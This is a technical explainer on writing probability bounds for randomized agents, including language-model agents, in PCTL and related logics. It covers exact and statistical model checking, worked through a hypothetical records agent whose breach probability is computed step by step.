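# Specifying and checking randomized agents with probabilistic temporal logic and statistical model checking

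## Randomized agents, Markov models and probabilities over runs

A randomized agent is a program, robot or other decision-maker that chooses some of its actions by chance, so it may act differently in the same situation. It follows a *randomized policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each available action in each situation. A *run* is one complete execution of the agent in its environment. A single good run is weak evidence about the next one, so requirements on such agents usually set a bound on a probability, for example that the agent releases a file to the wrong person in at most 3 percent of its runs. Computer scientists write such bounds in probabilistic temporal logic, a formal language for stating how a system behaves over time and how likely that behaviour must be. To check a bound, they either use model checking, in which an algorithm compares a mathematical model of the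 system with the formal requirement, or sample runs and apply a statistical test.

### Why agents act at random

Designers often want agents to act randomly. An agent that learns from experience has to try actions whose value it does not yet know, and if its environment keeps changing, it has to keep trying them. *A Constrained Randomized Shortest-Paths Framework for Optimal Exploration* (Lebichot, Guex and colleagues, 2018) adds that a deterministic policy makes an agent totally predictable and therefore easier to intercept. Players in game theory address the same problem with mixed strategies, drawing each move from a probability distribution. The paper also notes that agents that spread themselves over several paths cause less congestion than agents that all take the shortest one.

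An agent that sees only part of its situation can also benefit from choosing actions at random. *Strengthening Deterministic Policies for POMDPs* (2020) gives a small model where some states look alike to the agent. An agent that always takes the same action for the same observation reaches its goal with probability at most 0.5, while mixing the two available actions, in any proportion, raises this to 1. The gain depends on the restricted view, because a deterministic policy without memory is enough when the agent sees the full state and only has to maximise its chance of reaching a target, as Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021) note in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*.

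Language models are random for another reason. They produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step they compute a score for every possible next token. The software divides the scores by a number called the temperature, turns them into probabilities and draws a token. With two candidate tokens whose scores differ by 2, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12 at temperature 1, 0.73 and 0.27 at temperature 2, and 0.98 and 0.02 at temperature 0.5. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) describes a trade-off in programming tasks, where a high temperature explores more solutions but also yields more completely wrong ones. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, cite earlier findings that always taking the most likely token tends to give repetitive text, and that sampling several lines of reasoning and voting on the answer raises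 scores in mathematics. When a language model acts over many steps through tools, the sampled text determines its actions, so the agent has a randomized policy.

Setting the temperature to zero does not remove all the variation. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a recipe in which "eggs" has probability 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. Computers round numbers, the rounding depends on the order of the additions, and that order can depend on which other users' requests the server is processing at the same time. A tiny rounding difference can then make "butter" the more probable word, and the text after it may also change. This remaining variation is harder to model than deliberate sampling, because nobody sets its probabilities and they may shift with the load on the server.

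In traditional verification, as Courcoubetis and Yannakakis explain in *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification* (1995), a program is correct if all its computations satisfy the specification. Most randomized agents cannot meet this standard, because a policy fails if it gives a mistake any positive probability, whether one in two or one in a billion. A language model that samples from its full vocabulary gives every token a positive probability, so we can tell that it fails almost any such test without knowing anything else about it. Requiring every run to be correct is still sensible for actions that some mechanism outside the policy blocks altogether. For other actions, it is more useful to ask how probable a mistake is.

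### From a decision process to a Markov chain

Quantifying that requires a model of the agent's surroundings. The usual choice is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which has a finite set of states, one of them initial, and a set of available actions in each state. When the agent takes action a in state s, it moves to state s' with a known probability T(s,a,s'). In an example by Kwiatkowska and colleagues, when a robot on a grid chooses to move east, it does so with probability 0.6 and stays where it is with probability 0.4. Each state is also labelled with simple facts that hold there, such as "goal" or "hazard", so requirements can refer to these labels instead of individual states.

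A hypothetical records agent answers requests for personal files. It starts in state s0 when a request arrives. It should check the requester's identity, which takes it to s1, but sometimes it asks the requester to repeat the request, and occasionally it discloses the file without checking, a breach that leads to state u. From s1, the agent either delivers the file or hands the case over to a human (state h). Delivery usually ends in state d (done), but occasionally the session has expired and the agent returns to s0.

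| State | Action | Probability under the policy | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0, request received | check identity | 0.90 | s1 |
| s0 | ask again | 0.08 | s0 |
| s0 | disclose at once | 0.02 | u |
| s1, identity checked | deliver | 0.96 | d with 0.99, s0 with 0.01 |
| s1 | hand over to a human | 0.04 | h |

The states d, h and u are labelled "done", "human" and "breach". By convention, a request that reaches one of these states stays there forever, so that a finished run can be treated as an infinite one.

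The table combines an MDP with a policy. The MDP alone does not determine the probability of a breach, because it allows agents that behave differently. An agent that always discloses at once would breach with probability 1, and one that always checks first would never breach. When no policy is given, model checkers require the bound to hold for every possible policy. By that standard, "at most 3 percent" is false for this MDP, but that result doesn't show whether the particular agent in the table meets the bound.

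Fixing the policy removes the choices. What remains is a *Markov chain*, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one, through known probabilities. (With steps instead of continuous time, the literature calls it a discrete-time Markov chain, or DTMC.) The chain that a policy π produces from an MDP is the *induced chain*, and its transition probabilities are

$$P(s,s') = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\; T(s,a,s').$$

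The probability of moving from state s to state s' is the sum, over all actions, of the probability that the agent takes the action in s times the probability that the action leads to s'. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) gives the example of a trained agent that moves up with probability 0.3, where moving up leads to the neighbouring state with probability 0.2. The transition probability is therefore 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

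For the records agent the row for s0 needs no arithmetic, since each action there has a single outcome: s1 with 0.90, s0 with 0.08, u with 0.02. The row for s1 is

- to d: 0.96 × 0.99 = 0.9504
- to s0: 0.96 × 0.01 = 0.0096
- to h: 0.04 × 1 = 0.04

and these add up to 1. The 0.0096 is part agent and part environment, and the chain no longer shows which. That does no harm as long as one only wants the probability of an outcome. It matters to whoever has to repair the agent, because retraining can change the 0.96 but has no effect on how often sessions expire.

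The formula also assumes that the policy looks only at the current state, which Gross and Spieker state as a limit of their method. If the records agent became more careless each time it had to ask again, "request received" would no longer be one state, because the probability of disclosure would depend on how often the agent had been there. Memory can be added to the state, with one copy of s0 for the first request, another for the second and so on. In the general case, set out in *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (2025), the states of the induced chain are whole finite histories. The chain is still a Markov chain, but it may be infinite. A language model whose input at each step is the entire conversation so far is close to this case.

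### Probabilities over runs

In the induced chain, a run is a path, an infinite sequence of states in which every step has positive probability. Requirements concern sets of runs, such as all the runs that reach u. Because runs are infinite, many single runs have probability zero, so one cannot in general find the probability of a set by adding up the probabilities of its runs. Probability theory instead starts with sets of runs that share a finite beginning. The probability of such a set is the product of the transition probabilities along that beginning (times the probability of the first state, if the chain can start in several). In this standard construction, which Courcoubetis and Yannakakis use, these values determine the probability of every set of runs that a temporal formula can describe.

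The smoothest course for the records agent is s0, s1, d. Its probability is 0.90 × 0.9504 = 0.85536, so about 86 percent of requests end in two steps with the file in the right hands. For a breach within three steps there are four possible beginnings:

- s0, u: 0.02
- s0, s0, u: 0.08 × 0.02 = 0.0016
- s0, s0, s0, u: 0.08 × 0.08 × 0.02 = 0.000128
- s0, s1, s0, u: 0.90 × 0.0096 × 0.02 = 0.0001728

No run can start in two of these ways, so we can add their probabilities, which gives about 0.0219. This is higher than the policy's own rate of careless disclosure, 0.02, because each return to s0 gives the agent another chance to make the same mistake. Someone who looked only at the policy's action probabilities would miss this difference.

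The same arithmetic shows a second weakness of the "every run" standard, which is that an agent can fail it because of runs that have probability zero. The agent does not close the request on every run, because there is a run on which it asks again forever. Ten repetitions in a row already have a probability of only about one in a hundred billion, and the infinite run has probability zero. More generally, from s0 or s1 the agent closes the request within two steps with probability at least 0.91, so the runs that never end together have probability zero. The agent therefore closes every request eventually with probability 1. Early work on probabilistic programs adopted this weaker standard, under which a program is correct if the specification holds with probability 1. This solves the problem of the endless request but not that of the breach, whose probability is well above zero. The requirement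 about the breach needs a *threshold*, the number written into the bound, such as 0.03.

### Computing and sampling

There are two ways to check whether an agent's probability of satisfying a property is above or below a threshold. *Exact checking* computes the probability from the whole induced chain, up to numerical error. *Statistical model checking* (SMC) generates runs, records whether each one has the property, and draws a conclusion with a stated chance of error. *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) compares the two. Exact methods need a model with the right structure, and much time and memory when the model is large. SMC needs only a system that can be executed, but it never gives certainty, cannot handle choices that no policy has settled, and needs very many runs when the true probability is close to the threshold. With a threshold of 0.022 for the records agent,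 distinguishing the true probability from the threshold would take millions of runs, whereas exact checking of a five-state chain is immediate.

Sampling can be faster than exact checking when the model is large. *Approximate Probabilistic Model Checking* (Hérault, Lassaigne and colleagues, 2004) compares the two on a randomized protocol for the dining philosophers, a textbook problem in which neighbours around a table compete for shared forks. With three philosophers, the exact tool PRISM took 0.4 seconds and the sampling tool took 35. With 25, the model had about 10<sup>24</sup> states, and PRISM took about 2,470 seconds while the sampling tool took 531. PRISM ran out of memory at 30 philosophers, but the sampling tool handled 100 in a little over two hours. Its permitted error was 0.01, which is small enough for checking a property that should hold with probability 1. That error would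 be too large for the records agent, whose breach probability of about 0.022 is only 0.008 below a threshold of 0.03.

The exact approach is the older one. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, trace the field to the 1980s and to randomized algorithms, in which identical processes use chance to break the symmetry between them. These algorithms were hard to reason about, especially when many processes ran at once. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, who first published their results in 1988, showed how to compute the exact probability that a chain satisfies a temporal formula, in time polynomial in the size of the chain and exponential in the length of the formula. Hansson and Jonsson then proposed *probabilistic computation tree logic* (PCTL), which includes the threshold in the formula. Their 1994 journal article gives an algorithm for checking such formulas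 on Markov chains, and PCTL is still widely used.

Younes and Simmons introduced sampling to probabilistic verification in *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling* (2002). They used hypothesis testing to check systems whose timing was too complicated for the exact methods then available. The user sets the largest acceptable probabilities of rejecting a true property and of accepting a false one, and the procedure samples until it can meet both limits. Hérault and colleagues estimated the probability instead of testing it against a threshold, which let them fix the number of runs in advance. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues still treat these as the original papers on the method in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024). They also found that many later tools use statistical methods that give wrong answers more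 often than their stated error limits allow.

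## Writing the requirement as a probability bound

The requirement "The agent rarely discloses a file without a check" leaves open how rare is rare enough and how long to watch the agent before deciding. An engineer has to choose both to write the requirement in PCTL.

### The grammar of PCTL

PCTL has state formulas, which are true or false in a state, and path formulas, which are true or false of a run. With φ for state formulas and ψ for path formulas, the grammar is

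$$\varphi ::= \text{true} \mid a \mid \neg\varphi \mid \varphi\wedge\varphi \mid P_{\bowtie p}[\psi]$$

$$\psi ::= X\,\varphi \mid \varphi\;U\;\varphi \mid \varphi\;U^{\le k}\,\varphi$$

Here a is a label such as "breach", ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", ⋈ is one of <, ≤, ≥ and >, and p is the threshold. "Or" (∨) and "if ... then" (→) can be built from ¬ and ∧. The path operators mean the following:

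- X φ ("next"): φ holds in the second state of the run.
- φ₁ U φ₂ ("until"): the run reaches a state where φ₂ holds, and φ₁ holds in every state before that one.
- φ₁ U≤k φ₂ ("step-bounded until"): the same, and the run gets there within k steps.

Two abbreviations cover most practical requirements. F φ ("eventually") is short for true U φ, so it holds if the run ever reaches a state where φ holds. G φ ("always") holds if φ is true in every state of the run. Every run either reaches a breach or never does, so P≥0.97 [G ¬breach] and P≤0.03 [F breach] are the same requirement. F and G also have step-bounded versions.

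The formula P≤0.03 [ψ] is true in a state s if a run starting in s satisfies ψ with probability at most 0.03. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) uses a slightly more general form, with an interval of allowed probabilities instead of a single bound. If an MDP has no fixed policy, the bound must hold for every policy, so PRISM compares an upper bound with the largest probability under any policy, and a lower bound with the smallest.

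The negated formula ¬P≤0.03 [F breach] means that the probability of a breach is above 0.03. It is easy to misread as "the agent does not breach", which would be written P≤0 [F breach].

### Requirements for the records agent

The values below are for the induced chain of the records agent, starting in s0. The next section explains how to compute them.

| Formula | In plain English | Probability in the chain | Result |
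|---|---|---|---|
| P≤0.03 [F breach] | In at most 3 percent of runs, the agent ever discloses a file without a check. | 0.0219 | true |
| P≥0.9 [F done] | In at least 90 percent of runs, the agent eventually delivers the file properly. | 0.9386 | true |
| P≥0.9 [F≤3 done] | In at least 90 percent of runs, it does so within three steps. | 0.9238 | true |
| P≥0.95 [F P≤0.001 [F breach]] | In at least 95 percent of runs, the agent reaches a point from which a later breach has a chance of at most one in a thousand. | 0.9783 | true |

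The third requirement is sensitive to its step bound. With a bound of two steps instead of three, the probability drops to 0.855 and the formula becomes false, because an agent that asks again even once can no longer finish in time.

The last formula is nested and is read from the inside out. The inner part, P≤0.001 [F breach], is a state formula. It is true in d and h, where the request is closed, and also in s1, because a breach from there requires the session to expire and the agent then to be careless, which has a probability of about 0.0002. It is false in s0. The outer part therefore bounds the probability that the agent gets out of s0 without a breach. The inner threshold only classifies states as good or bad, so it is not multiplied by the outer one.

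An agent can satisfy a safety requirement without being useful. An agent that asks again forever never discloses anything, so its breach probability is 0 and it passes P≤0.03 [F breach]. The specification therefore also needs a requirement to deliver, which can be written with "eventually" (F done) or "until" (¬breach U done). In this chain, both formulas pick out the same runs because a breach ends the request. If staff could reopen a request after a breach, F done would count a run in which the agent first leaked the file and later delivered it correctly, but ¬breach U done would exclude it.

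Writing P=? instead of a bound returns the probability itself. This helps when nobody has chosen a threshold yet, and it shows by how much an agent meets a given bound. PRISM also accepts arithmetic on such queries. Dividing P=? [F breach] by P=? [F (breach ∨ human)] gives 0.357, so more than a third of the requests that do not end in delivery end in a breach.

Some requirements concern an average amount instead of a probability. For these, PRISM attaches a number, called a reward or cost, to states or transitions and adds an operator R for its expected total. If every step has a reward of 1, R≤2.5 [F (done ∨ human ∨ breach)] means that the agent closes a request in at most 2.5 steps on average. The true average is 2.08. Shortening the target to F done would make the expected total infinite, because about 6 percent of runs never reach "done" and PRISM defines the expected reward as infinite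 whenever the probability of missing the target is positive. A bound on the average also doesn't limit the slowest runs, so a requirement on those needs a step-bounded formula.

In PCTL, each path formula contains one temporal operator applied to state formulas. That rules out some natural questions. Suppose the operator of the records agent wants to know how often it asks again at least once and still delivers. Both facts must hold in the same run, and separate bounds cannot establish that. The agent asks again in 8.1 percent of runs and delivers in 93.9 percent, but these figures do not determine the overlap. Linear temporal logic (LTL) allows free combinations of temporal operators about a single run, and one can put such a formula inside P:

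P=? [ F (request ∧ X request) ∧ F done ]

The answer is 0.076. LTL can also describe recurring behaviour, as in G F send, which holds if the agent sends a message infinitely often. PCTL* includes both PCTL and LTL with a probability bound, so a formula can combine temporal operators freely and nest one P inside another.

### How long to watch the agent

An unbounded "eventually" can be the wrong requirement for an agent that runs indefinitely, such as one that monitors a network day and night, rather than stopping after one request. Suppose the agent does something harmful with probability 0.001 at each step, whatever has happened before. The probability of at least one harmful act within k steps is 1 − 0.999<sup>k</sup>, which is 0.095 for 100 steps and 0.63 for 1,000. Over an unlimited run it is 1, and it would still be 1 if the probability at each step were one in a billion. Both the more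 harmful agent and the safer one would therefore violate P≤0.03 [F harm].

The usual remedy is a step bound. P≤0.03 [F≤100 harm] is false at a hazard of 0.001 per step and becomes true when the hazard falls to about 0.0003. Another remedy is to bound a rate. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe this practice for safety-critical systems, where engineers tend to choose continuous-time models if they want the failure rate over a given period rather than the probability of ever failing. In PRISM one can also bound the expected number of harmful events within a given time, or the long-run share of time the system spends in a bad state.

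An agent can satisfy a step-bounded requirement just by being slow. Suppose a version of the records agent, at each step, either asks again with probability 0.99 or discloses the file with probability 0.01. Its probability of a breach within three steps is 1 − 0.99³, or about 0.0297, so it satisfies P≤0.03 [F≤3 breach], yet it eventually breaches with probability 1. The bound should be at least as long as the task can reasonably take, and it should again be paired with a requirement to finish. The meaning of the bound also depends on what one step of the model represents. A hundred tool calls by a language-model agent may contain many thousands of tokens, so a bound of 100 can cover far more behavior when a step is a tool call than when it is a token.

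### How rare is rare enough

The threshold applies to one run, but the people affected usually care about many. The records agent breaches with a probability of about 0.0219, which is within the bound of 0.03. Over 10,000 requests, that means about 219 breaches on average, and the bound would allow an average of 300. These averages hold whether or not the runs are independent. If they are independent, the chance of at least one breach in 100 requests is about 89 percent.

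It is therefore more sensible to derive the threshold from the total harm the organisation could accept. An office that handles 10,000 requests a month and accepts one breach a month on average needs a threshold of 0.0001. If it wants at most a 3 percent chance of any breach during the month, and the runs are independent, it needs a threshold of about 0.000003. The breach probability of the agent that passed at 0.03 is more than 200 times the first of these thresholds.

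Makarova and Abbas ask why a requirement should use 0.5 and not 0.51. They answer that engineers often derive such numbers from component failure rates and from a wider assurance case, the documented argument that a system is acceptable for its intended use. In established industries, technical standards help set these numbers. Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention safety integrity levels, which specify acceptable probabilities or rates of failure. An office that deploys a records agent has to make more of the argument for its numbers itself.

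PCTL can prohibit an act outright with the formula P≤0 [F breach]. For some acts people would rather have a prohibition than a small permitted rate, since a bound of 3 percent can look like permission for 300 breaches in 10,000 requests. In a finite Markov chain, the formula is as strict as requiring that no run ever reaches a breach, because any path that leads to one has positive probability.

A probability bound of zero is hard to satisfy. The records agent fails it, as would a language model that samples from its full vocabulary and can disclose files, so something outside the policy has to enforce the prohibition. The file store could, for example, refuse every release that lacks a valid identity check. If a refused attempt leaves the agent in s0, the probability of a breach becomes 0 for every policy, and this agent's probability of delivery rises from 0.939 to 0.960. The zero holds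 in the model, but in the real system it depends on the file store's software working correctly.

There are also norms for which a threshold below 1 is correct. Makarova and Abbas imagine a home-care robot whose users expect breakfast to follow the shower on most days, and medication to follow breakfast every day except on fasting days. Translating "most days" as probability 1 would be wrong. The objection still applies when failures are concentrated in one group. An overall failure rate of 0.03 is compatible with no failures for nine tenths of the requesters and a rate of 0.30 for the rest. Where that matters, the bound has to hold for each group separately.

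### Dividing a bound among components

Often no single team controls the whole system. The records agent, for example, may depend on an identity service that another company runs. Suppose the requirement is that a file reaches the wrong person in at most 3 percent of runs. An *assume-guarantee contract* divides this requirement: the agent's developers assume that the identity service gives the right verdict, and guarantee a limit on the agent's errors when it does. If the service is wrong in at most 2 percent of runs, and the agent sends the file to the wrong person in at most 1 percent of the runs with a right verdict, the whole system fails in at most 3 percent of runs. The two percentages can be added because every failed run has either a wrong verdict or a right verdict followed by an agent error. This bound holds even if the failures are not independent. However, the 1 percent limit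 must hold for the requests that actually arrive after a right verdict, so a figure measured on easier requests would not be enough.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) take this idea much further in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*. They argue that language-model agents can only be safe with three separately certified layers. The user layer checks the agent's plan against the user's intent and the applicable rules before the agent has observed anything. The operational layer checks whether the agent may act in the current situation once sensor data are available. The functional layer monitors the movements themselves, for example to prevent collisions. Each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption. They argue that three layers are needed because the necessary information arrives at three different times, so no check at one moment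 can cover everything.

The point about timing is sound, since nobody can verify before the start that a corridor will be free later. But the case for three layers is weaker than the title suggests. The central proposition is that any design with fewer than three certified stages either violates one of three stated conditions or "implicitly" rebuilds the three stages inside one component. A single component that did everything correctly would count as three hidden layers, so it is hard to see what could refute the claim. It is still reasonable to prefer boundaries that an auditor can inspect. The functional layer also concerns physical control, with limits on force and distance, which do not apply to the records agent because it has no body. Finally, the argument is about enforcing safety during a run. One can check whether the whole system satisfies P≤0.03 [F breach] by examining complete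 runs, without dividing the system into layers.

The paper's formulas deserve a check too, because a developer might use them to certify a system. Its example is a care robot whose layers hold with probabilities 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. All the figures are illustrative. The simplest lower bound on the probability that all three hold is

$$0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 - 2 = 0.77,$$

which is correct and, like the sum above, needs no independence. Bensalem and colleagues then add the probabilities that two layers fail together, 0.02 for each of the three pairs, and present the result, 0.83, as a better lower bound. It is in fact an upper bound. Adding all three pairs counts the runs in which every layer fails once too often, and one has to subtract them again. The paper does so in its next formula, with a probability of 0.004 for a failure of all three layers, and gets 0.826, which is below the supposed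 minimum of 0.83.

In this example the error is tiny, but it can be large. If three layers each fail in 5 percent of runs, always together because they share one language model, the system is safe in 95 percent of runs, but the faulty bound is 0.85 + 0.15 = 1. Adding the joint failure probabilities of only two of the three pairs gives a valid lower bound, which is 0.81 for the care robot.

A last formula multiplies conditional probabilities, 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.857. The paper describes both 0.857 and 0.826 as exact values for the same robot, so the inputs must contradict each other. The joint failure rates that lead to 0.826 imply conditional probabilities of about 0.916 and 0.949, not 0.94 and 0.96. The multiplication rule is correct, and it is useful when each factor can be estimated. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the factors is an open problem for language-model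 agents, whose steps all depend on what came before.

### Requiring an agent to be unpredictable

So far chance has been something to limit. A patrol robot, though, should vary its route so that an intruder cannot plan around it, and then the randomness is part of the requirement. If each patrol takes either the north or the south route, one can write

P≥0.4 [F north] ∧ P≥0.4 [F south].

If the environment is deterministic, a deterministic policy takes one route with probability 1 and the other with probability 0, so only a randomized policy can meet the bounds. If wind or traffic sometimes diverts the robot, a deterministic policy might also meet them, since the bounds do not distinguish between sources of chance. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2008) gives efficient algorithms for the general problem of finding a policy that meets several lower bounds at once.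 According to the paper, such a policy may need both randomization and memory. Makarova and Abbas search only among deterministic policies, so their method would not find the randomized policy that the patrol robot needs.

These lower bounds concern the probabilities of a single run. They do not require different runs to be independent. Consider a robot that tosses a coin on the first day and then alternates, north one day and south the next. On any given day, seen in advance, each route has probability 0.5, so the requirement holds. An intruder who has watched one patrol can nevertheless predict all the others. To exclude this robot, one can model the whole series of patrols as one long run, with the robot's memory in the state, and require the bounds afresh at the start of every patrol:

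P≥1 [ G (start → (P≥0.4 [¬home U north] ∧ P≥0.4 [¬home U south])) ]

Here "home" marks the state in which the robot returns to its base, and "start" marks the separate state in which it departs. After a day in the north, the alternating robot takes the north route with probability 0, so the formula is false.

Listing outcomes works for two routes but not for billions. *Reactive Control Improvisation* (Fremont and Seshia, 2018) instead requires that no single behaviour has a probability above a limit ρ. It combines this with a hard constraint, which must hold with probability 1, and a soft constraint, which must hold with probability at least 1 − ε. In one example, a drone patrols a 7 by 7 grid. The hard constraint is that it visits four places within 30 moves without hitting another drone. The soft constraint is that, with probability at least 3/4, it visits none of them twice. With ρ = 1/5,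 the drone needs at least five different ways of completing the patrol. The smallest limit the algorithm could achieve was 2.2 × 10<sup>-12</sup>, which implies at least 450 billion possible behaviours. Fremont and Seshia point out that PCTL has no concise way to state such a limit, and that a formula with a separate bound for each behaviour would be extremely long.

A low ρ does not guarantee useful variety, because two routes that differ in one unimportant move count as different behaviours. *Randomized Synthesis for Diversity and Cost Constraints with Control Improvisation* (2022) addresses this by requiring diversity in a chosen attribute of the behaviour, such as the order in which a patrol robot visits the buildings. *Entropy-Guided Control Improvisation* (2021) measures randomness by causal entropy, roughly the uncertainty about the agent's next actions given everything so far, and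 trades it off against performance. Entropy alone would be a poor requirement for the records agent, because careless disclosures count towards it. They contribute 0.11 of the 0.54 bits of entropy in the agent's choice in s0.

### Comparing runs with one another

A PCTL formula compares a probability with a fixed number, but some requirements compare one probability with another. Suppose the office keeps secret which files are under investigation. If the agent hands requests for these files to a human more often than other requests, anyone who sends enough requests can find out which files they are. The requirement is that the probability of a handover be the same for both kinds of file, whatever that probability is. Requirements like this, which relate several runs to each other, are called *hyperproperties*.

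Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour (2018), in *HyperPCTL*, extend PCTL with variables for the states in which runs start. If the model has an initial state for each kind of file, the requirement is

$$\forall\sigma.\,\forall\sigma'.\;(\text{init}_\sigma \wedge \text{init}_{\sigma'}) \rightarrow P(F\,\text{human}_\sigma) = P(F\,\text{human}_{\sigma'}).$$

The formula means that any two initial states have the same probability of eventually reaching a human. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour define its meaning using independent, parallel copies of the Markov chain. With two copies, each state of the combined chain is a pair of original states, and the probability of a joint step is the product of the two individual step probabilities. A chain with five states becomes one with 25, and each further variable in the formula multiplies the number of states by five. In their small example, one initial state reaches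 the target with probability 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 and the other with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2. Both equal 0.44, so the formula is true even though the runs take different routes.

The classic application is computer security. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour describe a program with two threads that alternate at random. One counts down from a secret number and then writes 2 into a public variable, while the other just writes 1. The larger the secret, the later the first thread finishes, and the more likely the final value is 2. The frequencies of the final values over many runs therefore reveal the secret, although no single run does. HyperPCTL can also express differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data may change the probabilities of a system's outputs.

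Exact equality is too strict for most trained agents, so it is more realistic to allow a small difference. Plain PCTL is sometimes enough to guarantee this. If the probability of a handover is between 0.03 and 0.05 from every initial state, no two kinds of file differ by more than 0.02. However, this range has to be fixed in advance, and an agent that treats all files alike but hands over 10 percent of them would fail.

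HyperPCTL\* also lets a formula name individual random runs. *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties* (2019) proves that HyperPCTL\* can express everything PCTL\* can and some things PCTL\* cannot. For example, a formula can ask how likely two independent runs on the same request are to end in the same way. For the records agent, the answer is 0.9386² + 0.0395² + 0.0219², or about 0.88, so a person who submits the same request twice gets different outcomes about 12 percent of the time. Independence is part of this question, unlike in the lower bounds for the patrol robot.

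All these logics consider only whether something happened in each run. *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (Ahmadian and Torfah, 2026) lets a formula measure how much happened, such as how many pages leaked, and then take the average, maximum or minimum over runs. Its motivating example is a password check, which always reveals at least whether a guess was right, so a rule against any leak would forbid every password system. It is more useful to measure the probability that the best single guess succeeds. For each run that supplies a guess, the formula averages success over the runs that supply the password, and then it takes the maximum over the guesses. For the records agent, the same pattern would give the expected number of leaked pages for the worst possible request.

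Ahmadian and Torfah estimate such values by sampling. For a simulated system with 10,000 possible passwords, their tool estimated the best guess at 0.188 when the true value was 0.185, using 17 million samples and a little over two minutes. With 10<sup>12</sup> passwords, it needed 37 million samples and came within 0.002 of the true value. Because the tool samples finite runs, its results hold only up to a fixed run length. The logic itself allows infinite runs, but a formula cannot take a new probability from a state reached in the middle of a run, as the nested formula for the records agent does. The estimate of the maximum also has weaker support than that of the average. The tool fits a curve to the largest sampled values and extrapolates, which relies on an assumption about the shape of the distribution and on large-sample approximations. If the worst request is also very rare, the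 sample may contain no evidence of it.

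## Computing the probability exactly from a model

The probabilities quoted so far for the records agent come from an algorithm that originated with Hansson and Jonsson. The algorithm takes a Markov chain and a PCTL formula and returns the set of states in which the formula is true. The agent meets the requirement if its initial state is in that set.

### From a formula to linear equations

The algorithm evaluates the innermost formulas first. For a label, it looks up the states that carry it, and for "not" and "and" it takes complements and intersections of sets. For a formula such as P≤0.03 [ψ], it computes the probability of ψ from every state and keeps the states where the bound holds. It then treats each evaluated inner formula as a new label. In P≥0.95 [F P≤0.001 [F breach]], the inner formula is true in s1, d and h, so the algorithm next computes the probability x of reaching any of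 these states from s0. The agent moves from s0 to s1 with probability 0.90 and stays in s0 with probability 0.08, so x = 0.90 + 0.08x, which gives x ≈ 0.978.

For the "next" operator, the probability of X φ is the sum of the transition probabilities into states where φ holds. "Until" and "eventually" take more work. The algorithm first finds the states whose probability is exactly 0 or exactly 1, using only the graph of transitions with positive probability. A state has probability 0 if no permitted path leads from it to the target. It has probability 1 if no path leads from it to a probability-0 state without passing through the target first.

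For F breach, the states d and h have probability 0 because the agent never leaves them, and u has probability 1. Only the probabilities for s0 and s1 still have to be calculated. For F (done ∨ human ∨ breach), the graph alone determines every probability. Every state can reach the target, so no state has probability 0, and therefore all five have probability 1. This confirms without arithmetic that the agent closes every request with probability 1. The result would be the same if the 0.90 were 0.10, as long as the same transitions stayed possible.

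Each open state then gets one linear equation. For F breach these are

$$x_0 = 0.90\,x_1 + 0.08\,x_0 + 0.02, \qquad x_1 = 0.0096\,x_0.$$

Substituting the second into the first gives x0 = 0.02/0.91136, or about 0.0219, so s0 satisfies P≤0.03 [F breach] but not P≤0.02 [F breach]. The graph search has to come before the equations because d leads only to itself. Without the search, d's equation would be x = x, which every number satisfies, so the system would have infinitely many solutions.

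Expected rewards satisfy almost the same equations, with the current step's reward added. If y0 and y1 are the expected numbers of steps until the request is closed, then y0 = 1 + 0.90y1 + 0.08y0 and y1 = 1 + 0.0096y0. The solution is y0 = 1.9/0.91136 ≈ 2.08 steps, the value quoted earlier.

An LTL formula can depend on what the run has already done, so the checker first translates it into an automaton, a machine that tracks progress through the formula, and combines this with the chain. For example, the formula may require that the records agent asks again at least once and still delivers. The automaton then tracks whether the agent has asked again, so the combined chain has two copies each of s0 and s1, one for "yes" and one for "no". Let y be the probability of satisfying the formula from the "no" copy of s0. With probability 0.08 the agent asks again, and it then delivers with probability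 0.9386. With probability 0.90 × 0.0096 it returns to s0 through an expired session without having asked again. So y = 0.08 × 0.9386 + 0.00864y, which gives y ≈ 0.076.

The extra memory can add a lot of computation. For MDPs, Kwiatkowska and colleagues give a running time polynomial in the size of the model and, if each path formula contains only one temporal operator, linear in the length of the formula. With full LTL, the time can grow doubly exponentially with its length. Handwritten formulas are usually short, though, and in practice the size of the model is more often the obstacle.

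### Value iteration and when to stop it

Solving the equations by direct elimination can take far too much time and memory when there are millions of unknowns, so most tools approximate the solution by *value iteration*. They set the values of the target states to 1 and all others to 0, substitute these into the right-hand sides of the equations to get new values, and repeat.

After k rounds, the value of a state is the probability of reaching the target within k steps. The same procedure can therefore evaluate step-bounded formulas by stopping after k rounds. For the records agent, the probability of a breach is 0.02 within one step, 0.0216 within two and 0.0219 within three. After five rounds, the value is within a millionth of the unbounded probability.

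For an unbounded formula, the software needs a rule for when to stop. Many tools stop when a round changes the values by less than some tolerance, but the error can still be large at that point. For example, a chain might stay where it is with probability 0.9999 at each step and move to "goal" or to "failure" with probability 0.00005 each. By symmetry, it reaches the goal with probability 0.5. The first round raises the estimate from 0 to 0.00005, so a tool with a tolerance of 0.0001 stops there and returns a result ten thousand times too small.

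Even with a stricter tolerance of one in a million, the tool runs for about 39,000 rounds and returns 0.49, because the remaining error in this chain is always 9,999 times the latest change. Value iteration approaches the answer from below, so stopping early also makes a harmful outcome look less likely than it is. When the requirement is an upper bound, an underestimate is more dangerous than an overestimate.

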